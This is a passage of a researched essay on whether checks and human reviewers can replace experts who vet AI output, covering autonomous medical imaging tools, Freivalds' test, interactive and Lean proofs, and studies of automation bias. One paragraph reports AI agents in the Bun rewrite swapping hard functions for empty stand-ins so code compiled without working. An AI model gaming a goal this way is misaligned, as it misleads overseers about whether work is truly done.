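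Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol would withdraw the expert from only some cases. In a 2025 editorial, they argued that AI and radiologists should mostly have separate roles. In one arrangement they describe, an AI system handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest. For example, a system might clear normal scans and send only abnormal ones to a radiologist. RSNA reports that they don't think complete automation is best on current evidence. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which makes imaging software.

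### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software analyzes the photographs without a doctor interpreting them. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be tested again in 12 months. The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

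To win authorization, the company tested the system on 900 patients in primary care clinics. Specialists at a reading center determined the correct answers from more detailed images. The trial's minimum targets were 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. The system achieved about 87% and 90%.

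The FDA accepted a test for diabetic eye disease that misses about one case in eight, and it didn't require the company to show that eye doctors miss more. Access was part of the reason, as the agency pointed out that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. The disease also tends to progress slowly, so next year's test may catch what this year's missed.

If the photographs are too poor to read, the worker retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. Patients whose photographs are still unusable go to a specialist. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the test as LumineticsCore. Medicare has paid for autonomous retinal tests since 2021, and the FDA has cleared competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

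### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In Europe, ChestLink, software made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, can issue a chest X-ray report by itself when it is highly confident that an adult's X-ray shows nothing abnormal. It sends every other X-ray to a radiologist, who reads it as before.

Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients. It recognized 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as needing a radiologist, while the hospitals' reports identified only 72.3% as abnormal. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%.

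This comparison makes the tool look better than it should, because its task was much easier than the radiologists'. It could send any doubtful X-ray to a human, and it sent 309 of the 429 normal ones. A tool that sent every X-ray to a radiologist would have scored 100%.

The X-rays the AI cleared are a better guide to its safety. Of these 130 X-rays, 120 were normal and nine had only minor abnormalities, such as an extra rib. The other showed a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man. The hospital's radiology report had also missed it, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), so a radiologist's reading didn't help in his case. But one critical miss among 130 cleared X-rays is far more than one in 1,000, and the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

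The tool also saved less work than its sensitivity might suggest. The normal X-rays it cleared made up only 7.8% of all X-rays, and 11.6% of X-rays among outpatients. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a later study at several hospitals, put the possible saving at 15%. Oxipit itself claims 15% to 40%.

Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification for autonomous use in 2022. Before a hospital switches it on, the company analyzes the hospital's past X-rays and reports to estimate how many ChestLink could safely clear. The medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and now offers the product to hospitals ready to take normal X-rays off their radiologists' lists, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Plesner and his co-authors were more cautious than the vendor and suggested that radiologists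 should still review the automated reports in the next round of studies.

### From narrow tasks to open-ended advice

Critics object that these successes are little evidence of how a general AI doctor would perform. Each system answers one question about one kind of image, and if it is wrong, the patient has another chance. The diabetic patient returns in a year. For the Danish man with pneumonia, a CT scan five hours after his X-ray showed what everyone had missed.

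A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no such second chance, because if it tells her she has heartburn, she may go to bed instead of seeking care. She also decides what to tell the chatbot, whereas a retinal camera takes the same kind of picture of everyone. In a study by the Oxford Internet Institute, 1,200 volunteers posed as patients and described medical scenarios to chatbots. Those conversations led to the right condition only 34% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review. Newer models may do better, but they will still depend on what the patient thinks to mention.

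Supporters reply that regulators can grant autonomy one task at a time. Mesko (2026) argues in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* that an AI system should have a defined scope of practice, as human professionals do, and that the scope should widen only as clinical studies justify it. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 similarly suggests first testing a device's knowledge and safety, then confirming that it works in realistic conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One way to confirm this is to run the device silently alongside clinicians before anyone relies on it.

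I think this is a good reply to the claim that AI should never act alone, but accepting it means giving up the simplest version of the argument for withdrawing the expert. A system that beats doctors on average would still need separate evidence for each task it takes over. Companies may also try to widen a system's scope faster than the evidence allows. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned that a vendor may be able to change its tool significantly with less scrutiny once a health system has adopted it.

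Gleason compares the process to self-driving cars moving from test tracks to city streets. But a car crash is hard to miss, while a patient harmed by a wrong renewal may never learn the cause. Regulators who widen an AI system's scope because nobody has reported harm could therefore be missing errors it has already made.

Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. Another Utah pilot lets AI treat acne, but only with creams and other topical treatments from a fixed list. Software can follow that rule without any medical judgment. A rule that restricts renewals to stable patients is harder to follow, because the system has to determine whether a patient is stable, and she may not have had the blood test that would show it.

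## The view that checks can replace the expert, and the conditions they must meet

People who would replace the expert with checks think a client doesn't need to know how to produce an answer, as long as she can run a check that a wrong answer would probably fail. They want more safeguards like the one in Utah's acne pilot, where a patient can look up whether her new cream is on the state's list, even if she knows nothing about skin. Similarly, someone who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm in a minute or two that a completed grid repeats no digit in any row, column or box.

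Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply this idea to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They ask when a person who can't see inside the model may accept a claim she could not have worked out herself. She has to test the claim against something the model doesn't control, such as an official record or the toss of a coin, because the model's explanation can be persuasive and still be wrong.

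### What a check needs

The acne list is a weak check because a cream on it may still be wrong for her. How far a check can replace an expert depends on six conditions.

The client needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the conditions a correct answer must meet. She also has to understand it, or she can't know what it means for an answer to pass the check. The rules of sudoku are a specification, but "the right treatment for me" isn't, because two competent doctors could disagree about whether a given treatment meets it.

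The check must also be easier than the task. If checking a legal brief takes a lawyer a day, the possibility of checking it doesn't help a client who can't afford a lawyer.

Soundness means that every wrong answer, not just the average one, has only a small, known probability of passing. The system described earlier errs once in 1,000 answers, but all its errors fall on patients who have one kidney disease. The average error rate understates the risk to a patient with the disease, whereas a sound check protects her as well as anyone else. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, which limits the chance of accepting any particular false claim, however the model answers the questions.

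The checker's errors should be independent of the system's. Suppose a company misreads the tax rule on home offices, then writes both the program that fills in a return and the program that reviews it. Both programs will calculate the same wrong figure, so the review will miss the error.

Many checks cover only part of an answer, so the client also needs to know when the system's confidence is low and which parts are unverified. She can then take those parts to a person.

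Finally, where a wrong answer can still get past the checks, she needs time to notice and undo the harm. The diabetic eye test's misses are tolerable partly because patients return in a year, but the same miss rate would be much worse in a test for heart attacks.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that meets these conditions unusually well. It tests whether the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, is correct. Multiplying large matrices takes a lot of work.

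Suppose two customers want bread and cheese. The first wants one loaf and two cheeses, and the second wants three loaves and four cheeses, so the order matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). A loaf costs $2 at the first shop and $3 at the second, and a cheese costs $5 at the first and $4 at the second, so the price matrix B has the rows (2, 3) and (5, 4). The product AB gives each customer's bill at each shop. For example, the first customer would pay 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 = $12 at the first shop.

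An AI system claims that the bills are C, with the rows (12, 11) and (26, 24). The last number is wrong, because the second customer's bill at the second shop is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = $25. The client can detect this without calculating all the bills:

1. She tosses a coin for each shop and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This gives a random vector r, such as (1, 1).
2. She multiplies B by r. With r = (1, 1), this just adds the two shops' prices for each product, giving (5, 9).
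3. She multiplies A by the result. The first entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 9 = 23 and the second is 3 × 5 + 4 × 9 = 51.
4. She multiplies the claimed answer C by r, which adds the two bills in each row and gives (23, 50).
5. She compares the two results. If C were right, they would match. Since 51 is not 50, she rejects C.

Two coins can land in four ways, and the wrong answer fails in two of them.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
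|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 5) | (12, 26) | (12, 26) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (11, 25) | (11, 24) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (5, 9) | (23, 51) | (23, 50) | Fails |

A wrong answer passes at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference C − AB. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d. C passes only if the row of D containing d, multiplied by r, comes to zero. Suppose every coin has been tossed except the one that goes with d, and the total so far is s. The total stays at s if the last coin lands tails and becomes s + d if it lands heads. These two numbers differ, so at most one of them can be zero, and C has at most an even chance of passing.

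Each round uses new coin flips, so a wrong answer passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A right answer always passes, so the test avoids the false corrections that can make human review counterproductive. If a system gets one product in 1,000 wrong, fewer than one answer in a billion will be both wrong and accepted after 20 rounds.

One round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is about three million small multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product by the usual method. Twenty rounds take about 6% of the work of computing the full product. In the example with two customers and two shops, though, the client would do better to work out the bills herself.

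The client must toss her coins after the system has given its final answer. If the system had access to her choice of (1, 0) beforehand, it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check.

The test shows only that C is the product of A and B. If the shop has raised its prices since somebody wrote down B, every bill may be wrong and C will still pass. An AI model's calculations can likewise be correct when its answer is wrong. *Maverick* (2026) uses Freivalds' method in a scheme for verifying an LLM's calculations when another party's computer runs the model. Such a scheme could show a client that the computer had run the model faithfully, but the model might still give her bad advice about her tablets.

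### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test is a simple case of an interactive proof, in which a powerful "prover" that nobody has to trust gives an answer and a weaker "verifier" asks the prover unpredictable questions.

In a standard teaching example, a color-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not depending on a coin toss, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, the friend always answers correctly, but if they don't, he can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she can therefore be justifiably confident that the colors differ, even though she can't see the difference.

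An interactive proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also expose a false claim with high probability, even if the prover cheats and has unlimited computing power. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover or be as capable as it is. According to Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, such methods can in principle let a cell phone monitor an untrusted supercomputer.

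Random questions alone don't achieve this. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who asks an LLM for a conference schedule in which no speaker has to be in two places at once. She lists all the schedule's requirements, picks one at random and compares it with the records. If the schedule violates one of 100 requirements, each pick has a 1% chance of finding the violation. She would need 459 picks to bring the chance of missing it below 1%, so checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

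Interactive proofs avoid this problem by spreading a single error across the whole answer. Suppose two people want to know whether their lists of 100 numbers are identical. If they compare one random entry, they will usually miss a single difference. Instead, they can each treat their list as the coefficients of a polynomial and compare the polynomials' values at one random point out of 10,007, using remainders after division by 10,007. Different polynomials of this size agree at no more than 99 points, so one comparison catches even a single difference about 99% of the time.

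Theorists showed around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for an enormous range of computations, but the proofs were impractical for a long time. Thaler writes that early designs, if implemented naively, would have taken the prover trillions of years even for short computations. The overhead has fallen dramatically since then but is still significant, mainly for the prover.

These methods also work only on exact statements, which is a bigger obstacle for most clients. Nobody has a way to encode a lease so that one unfair clause causes errors in half of the encoded text. A client who samples the clauses of a lease has the same problem as the organizer sampling her schedule, and she also may not recognize the unfair clause if she picks it.

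Clients also make mistakes when they run checks. Suppose a wrong answer passes a perfectly executed check with probability q, and the client executes it correctly with probability at least c. Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong answer then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

In Freivalds' test, q, the chance that a wrong answer passes a correctly executed round, is at most 1/2. If the client executes each round correctly 90% of the time, a wrong answer can pass a round with probability up to 0.55. She then needs 24 rounds to bring the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million, only four more than if she made no mistakes. But her mistakes can also make a right answer fail, and in the worst case a right answer would pass all 24 rounds only about 8% of the time. If she executes 99% of rounds correctly, 21 rounds are enough, and a right answer passes them all at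 least 81% of the time.

So a client should probably leave the arithmetic to a simple program, but then she has to trust the program. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with a second LLM playing the client, so they have no data on how reliably people carry out such checks.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof. Unlike Freivalds' test, this check uses no randomness, though a bug in the kernel could in theory let an invalid proof through. Checking the proof again with a second kernel, written by other people, reduces that risk.

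*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the technology company noze, describes what a reader still has to inspect. The writer may have added an axiom, and so assumed something that needed proof. The writer may also have used the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof for now, or relied on a larger body of software for part of the check. Anyone can look for these by following instructions. But the reader must also judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the title, and Lean's proof-checking kernel can't help with that.

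In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, all with Lean proofs. According to noze, the main files had no gaps or added axioms. A mathematician could check whether the formal statements were the intended ones by reading 12 statements instead of the paper's 249 pages. A layperson could confirm that OpenAI had proved something but not what it had proved, because the statements concern such things as von Neumann algebras.

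OpenAI's next big release was less uniformly checked. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. It also acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

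Two manuscripts in this collection may look equally convincing but deserve very different amounts of trust. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a reader can rerun the check on her own computer. Otherwise, she has to wait for specialists, who often need months or years to review a major result. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

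Expert review would be hard to provide at this scale. When an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, independent mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. Assigning nine mathematicians to each of the 372 families would mean more than 3,300 assignments. Few specialists can judge any one of these results, and they have other work to do.

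### Software tests

Few programs have a formal proof, so developers rely mostly on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as it should. A recent case shows how much good tests can catch and what they miss.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an Anthropic model to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. The AI agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success, but he also published a detailed account of its failures.

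Nobody could carefully read a million new lines in that time. Sumner relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which on Linux compare the program's behavior with the expected result about 1.4 million times. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. They were also older than the translation, so they couldn't contain a misunderstanding that the AI introduced while translating. At the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and eventually every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

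The new version nevertheless had at least 19 faults that the old one lacked. In one, the translated code put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users run, so that version failed in some projects even though the debug version worked. In another, a placeholder value cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A milder fault added a stray letter to package names on the screen.

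Tests like these aren't sound in the strict sense. A wrong matrix product fails the check on at least half of all possible coin tosses, but a faulty program may fail on only a few inputs, and there is no reason to expect a tester to have thought of them. Passing a million comparisons is strong evidence that Bun works in ordinary use, but it doesn't give a probability that Bun is free of serious faults.

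Weak tests can also steer an AI system toward the wrong goal. At one stage Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile, meaning that the computer could translate them into runnable form. The agents achieved this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't work as intended. Sumner, an expert, noticed and changed the instructions. He also read a lot of the code himself. The Bun case therefore shows that a test suite can reduce the need for expert review, but not that a layperson can manage without an expert.

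Companies that used the new Bun were in a position closer to a client's. Engineers at Prisma, whose cloud service runs on Bun, tested how the new version behaved under their own workload. They wrote that they hadn't tried to settle whether people can trust automatically translated software in general. The old version had leaked memory and failed to recover after a pause, and the new one passed the same tests. This approach is sensible for anyone with a narrow need, because it is much easier to specify what software must do for one use than for every use. Prisma could also have gone back to the old version if a fault had appeared later, whereas a patient can't undo a harmful dose.

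### Cited sources

Legal or medical advice in ordinary prose usually has no kernel or test suite to check it, but the client can ask the system for its sources and look them up.

Suppose a tenant has moved out without leaving a forwarding address, and her landlord keeps her deposit. An AI system tells her that he must return it anyway and cites a decision by her state's appeals court. She can search a free database to confirm that the case exists, then search the decision for the sentence the system quoted. These checks take a few minutes and catch nearly all fabrications, including made-up citations like those that have embarrassed lawyers.

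But she may not be able to tell whether the case supports the claim. The quoted sentence could come from a dissenting judge, or from the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject. The legislature may have changed the law since. Perhaps the tenant in that case had given her new address over the phone, and the court thought this decisive. A lawyer would look for such problems, but a layperson may not know they exist. Even a careful reading of the cited case won't reveal that the system left out another case that went the other way.

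Checking that cited cases exist may therefore become less useful as AI systems improve. If developers stop their systems from inventing cases, a lookup will nearly always confirm that the case exists, and it won't catch the errors that remain. A client who finds that ten citations are all genuine may then trust the legal argument more than she should.

Software can take the check a little further. FActScore, a method Zhang and colleagues mention, splits a text into factual claims and compares each with a reference source. This works best when a claim is a plain fact, such as the date of a decision. To decide whether a precedent applies to the tenant's situation, the software has to make a legal judgment, and the client needs some reason to trust that judgment too.

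### Who says what counts as correct?

The main objection to replacing experts with checks is that a sound check can still test the wrong thing, so a client may need an expert to say whether the specification captures what she wants.

The statement "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no even primes greater than 2. A person or an AI translating a theorem into Lean can accidentally create a similar statement by adding conditions that nothing satisfies. The proof is then trivial, and the kernel accepts it. As noze points out, a mistranslation triggers no alarm and leaves "a theorem that is true and off target".

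AI-written proofs make this a practical concern, because the same kind of system may write both the proof and the formal statement. The files for OpenAI's ten results in August gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed them, and human peer review had not yet begun. Zhang and colleagues warn that one well-known method for turning informal proofs into formal ones may prove a different theorem from the original. These are reasons to read formal statements carefully, but they don't establish how often the statements are wrong.

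The gap is usually wider in medicine and law. A mathematician at least knows which theorem she wants proved, but a patient may not know what to ask, and she cannot find the right question by checking the answer.

Supporters of checks can reply that an expert need only write a specification once for many clients to use it. In the earlier example of metformin and failing kidneys, the drug's American label rules out its use if eGFR, a standard measure of kidney function, is below 30. The patient can compare the number on her last blood test with 30 without understanding kidneys. Doctors and regulators did the hard part by choosing the threshold, so she can now find an error that only an expert could see before.

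Such rules could save a lot of expert time. In a hypothetical case where experts spent a total of 1,000 hours writing and testing a set of rules that 100,000 clients used, each client would have used 36 seconds of expert time, which is too little for any doctor to reassess a prescription.

An error in the rules would affect everyone who relied on them, much as a flaw in the AI system would. But the rules can be short and public, which makes them easier to scrutinize than millions of answers. Outside experts can debate, for example, whether a threshold should be 30 or 45.

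I think this reply works where clients' problems are similar, but it concedes that experts are still needed to write the rules, update them and decide whom they cover. The kidney rule protects a patient against one known danger if her blood test is recent. It doesn't help a patient whose problem the experts didn't anticipate, and she may have no way of knowing that they missed it.

### A tax return, a contract and a diagnosis

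The table applies the six conditions to three cases: an employee's tax return in the United States, a lease that an AI system has drafted for a tenant, and an AI system's opinion that a patient's chest pain is heartburn.

| Condition | Tax return | Lease | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification the client understands | Mostly, through published forms and rules | For rent and dates, but less so for legal effects | No |
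| Check easier than the task | Yes | Only for the plain terms | Only if a suitable test is available |
| Soundness | High for arithmetic, low for omissions | Unknown | Known for some laboratory tests |
| Independent checker | Another company's software, and the tax authority's records | A lawyer or a standard lease | A laboratory test |
| Signal when unsure | The system can flag unusual income | The system can flag unusual clauses | The system can refer the patient |
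| Time to undo harm | Often years, possibly with interest and penalties | Little after signing | Perhaps only hours |

The tax return comes closest to meeting all six conditions. The client can compare each figure with her wage statement and run the same documents through a rival company's program. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Both could make the same mistake, but her employer and bank also report her wages and interest to the tax authority, which may notice missing income. It is less likely to notice a deduction she failed to claim, though if she finds out, she can usually amend the return within three years to get a refund. Checking is harder for someone who runs a business from home, because the rules require judgments about which expenses count, and she may want an accountant for that part.

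Leases look much less promising, because the tenant can't tell what a clause will do in court. She can do better by using a standard lease as the specification. Suppose a housing charity's lawyers publish one with blanks for the names, rent and dates. She can then check whether the AI system's draft matches it, rather than whether the draft is a good lease, and a simple comparison program will show her every altered word. If clause 14 has changed, she can insist on the original or pay a lawyer to look at that clause alone. This works for ordinary rentals but not for an unusual deal, such as the sale of a business, where no standard text fits.

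The correct diagnosis is a fact about the patient's body, so comparing documents won't reveal it, but a cheap test sometimes can. If a system diagnoses a sore throat as strep, a throat swab provides evidence that doesn't depend on the system's reasoning, although swabs miss some infections. Waiting is sometimes a reasonable check too, as with a cold that should clear up in a week. Neither check is adequate for chest pain at home. Telling heartburn from a heart attack may take a heart tracing and repeated blood tests, and if the system is wrong, the patient could die while waiting for the pain to go away.

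## Whether experts catch errors that are rare

If an AI system mistakes a patient's heart attack for heartburn, she can't discover the error at home in time. A doctor reviewing the system's answers might save her, but only if he notices this wrong answer among hundreds of correct ones. The earlier worked example used an invented figure of 60% for the share of errors a reviewer catches. The real share may be lower when the system is nearly always right, for two reasons.

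Two effects can make experts miss rare errors. The first is the prevalence effect, which makes rare targets easier to miss even when no machine is involved. The second is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily, even if it is often wrong.

A doctor who reviews a system that errs once in 1,000 cases could be subject to both the prevalence effect and automation bias. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, as when a guard watches for intruders who almost never come. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over contrary evidence, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. A remedy for one may not help with the other.

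### When the target is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Many later experiments have found the same pattern.

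Participants still missed more of the rare targets when experimenters let them take back mistaken presses of the "absent" key. Pressing that key out of habit, which some psychologists suspected was the cause, therefore doesn't fully explain the misses. Kunar describes two other causes. People stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and eye tracking shows that they often never look at the target they miss. They also want more evidence before they say that a target is there.

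People looking for a rare target are often right to want more evidence before reporting one, because most things that look like the target are something else. This caution also tends to reduce false alarms. A doctor who rarely sees the system err may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors but also wrongly overrule fewer of its correct answers.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an added case. The additions raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

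Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours. Now that half the cases showed cancer, they missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. The readers also raised more false alarms, on 27% of the healthy cases compared with 20% in the clinic, although the difference could be due to chance.

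The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it probably doesn't explain the result. But a clinic may have more interruptions than a laboratory, and the study couldn't separate the effects of such differences from the effect of rarity.

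*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts older vigilance experiments, where the target appeared briefly and vanished, with screening, where the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. The radiologists in the clinic could have looked for longer, but they still missed cancers that they or their colleagues later found.

Reviewing an AI system's advice often involves more judgment than search, so it matters whether rarity also affects judgment. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. Each picture showed a cell to classify, so the students had little to search. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

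Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more rare errors. When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students, the group missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer most people give, and when targets are rare that answer can be wrong. For example, if three people each independently have a 51.1% chance of missing a cell, the chance that at least two of them miss it is 51.6%. Letting any one reviewer raise the alarm would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

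### When the answer comes from a machine

Kunar also studied computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. She trained students to look for cancers on mammograms, 10% of which contained one. The software marked the right place for 60% of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20% and left the rest unmarked. When the marks appeared with the image, the students missed only 6% of the correctly marked cancers but many more of the others.

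A marked cancer is easier to find, so this difference alone doesn't establish that the students trusted the software too much. Better evidence comes from experiments that included a group without the software. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that people using the software miss the cancers it fails to mark more often than people working without it.

The marks might simply draw the eye away from the rest of the image, so Patterson and Kunar replaced them with a written message beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present". The 152 students in their experiments still relied too much on the software, and more so when every image came with a verdict than when a message appeared only for suspected cancers. An AI system that answers every case and leaves a doctor to approve the answers resembles the first arrangement, which led to more over-reliance.

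These readers were students, and the software was right about only 67% of the images. A doctor has more knowledge to challenge a machine with, but she also has a much better reason to trust one that is right 99.9% of the time.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI could resist its errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

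Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The physicians with error-free advice also put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These figures cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with an error. That isn't quite a detection rate, because consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, and some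 of the rest may have avoided an error only because they never saw it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a mistake in a textbook, or hears one from a colleague, will probably do worse too. A trial could show that physicians defer to machines in particular only if another group received the same errors from a human source. Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so their results don't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

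Patients get the wrong diagnosis whether their doctor believes a machine or a colleague, so the objection matters less to them. It does matter when choosing a remedy, because a warning about machines won't help a doctor who would have believed a colleague just as readily.

The trial is also weak evidence about rare errors, because half of the suggestions in the flawed group were wrong. A physician who caught one error had good reason to distrust the next suggestion, but someone reviewing a system that has been right 999 times in a row has no such warning.

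### Which errors get through

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists examine 115 slides of throat tissue, once alone and once with an AI system's diagnosis and confidence score. The two readings were at least two weeks apart.

The study's figures imply that the AI missed six of the 39 invasive cancers. Eight pathologists read each slide, so they had 48 chances to catch a cancer the AI had missed. They caught it in 29 of those readings (60%) and missed it in the other 19.

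The AI can't fairly be blamed for all 19, because the pathologists had also missed the cancer in 14 of those cases when they read the same slides alone. They had found it in the other five. The six slides were hard to read because the tissue was crushed or cut at an angle, or because the cancer lay beneath a normal surface. The pathologists' errors were correlated with the AI's, so they were least able to correct it on slides that they found difficult themselves.

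The AI had given all six slides a low confidence score, but the less experienced pathologists followed its diagnosis anyway. Specialists in head and neck disease also missed cancers on these slides, though their wrong answers tended to be closer to the correct diagnosis. The pathologists as a group still found 88.8% of cancers with the AI and 82.7% without it, so the AI helped more often than it misled them.

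### Supervising an agent

When an AI agent carries out a whole task, the reviewer may not know where to look for an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect, which those tests missed, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

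In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. The table shows how far they got.

| Step reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
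| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more by reading and editing the code directly. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. Most didn't realize that these checks were inadequate. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A record that a reviewer ran some tests is therefore poor evidence that she could have found an error.

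A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. If the result holds up, it is a serious problem for reviewing accurate systems, because hundreds of correct answers may separate one error from the next.

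Most participants were programmers of intermediate skill, not experts. Knowledge helped, as the seven who called themselves advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. But even the advanced programmers missed 43% of them, even though defects were common, appearing in a third of their tasks.

### One error in 1,000

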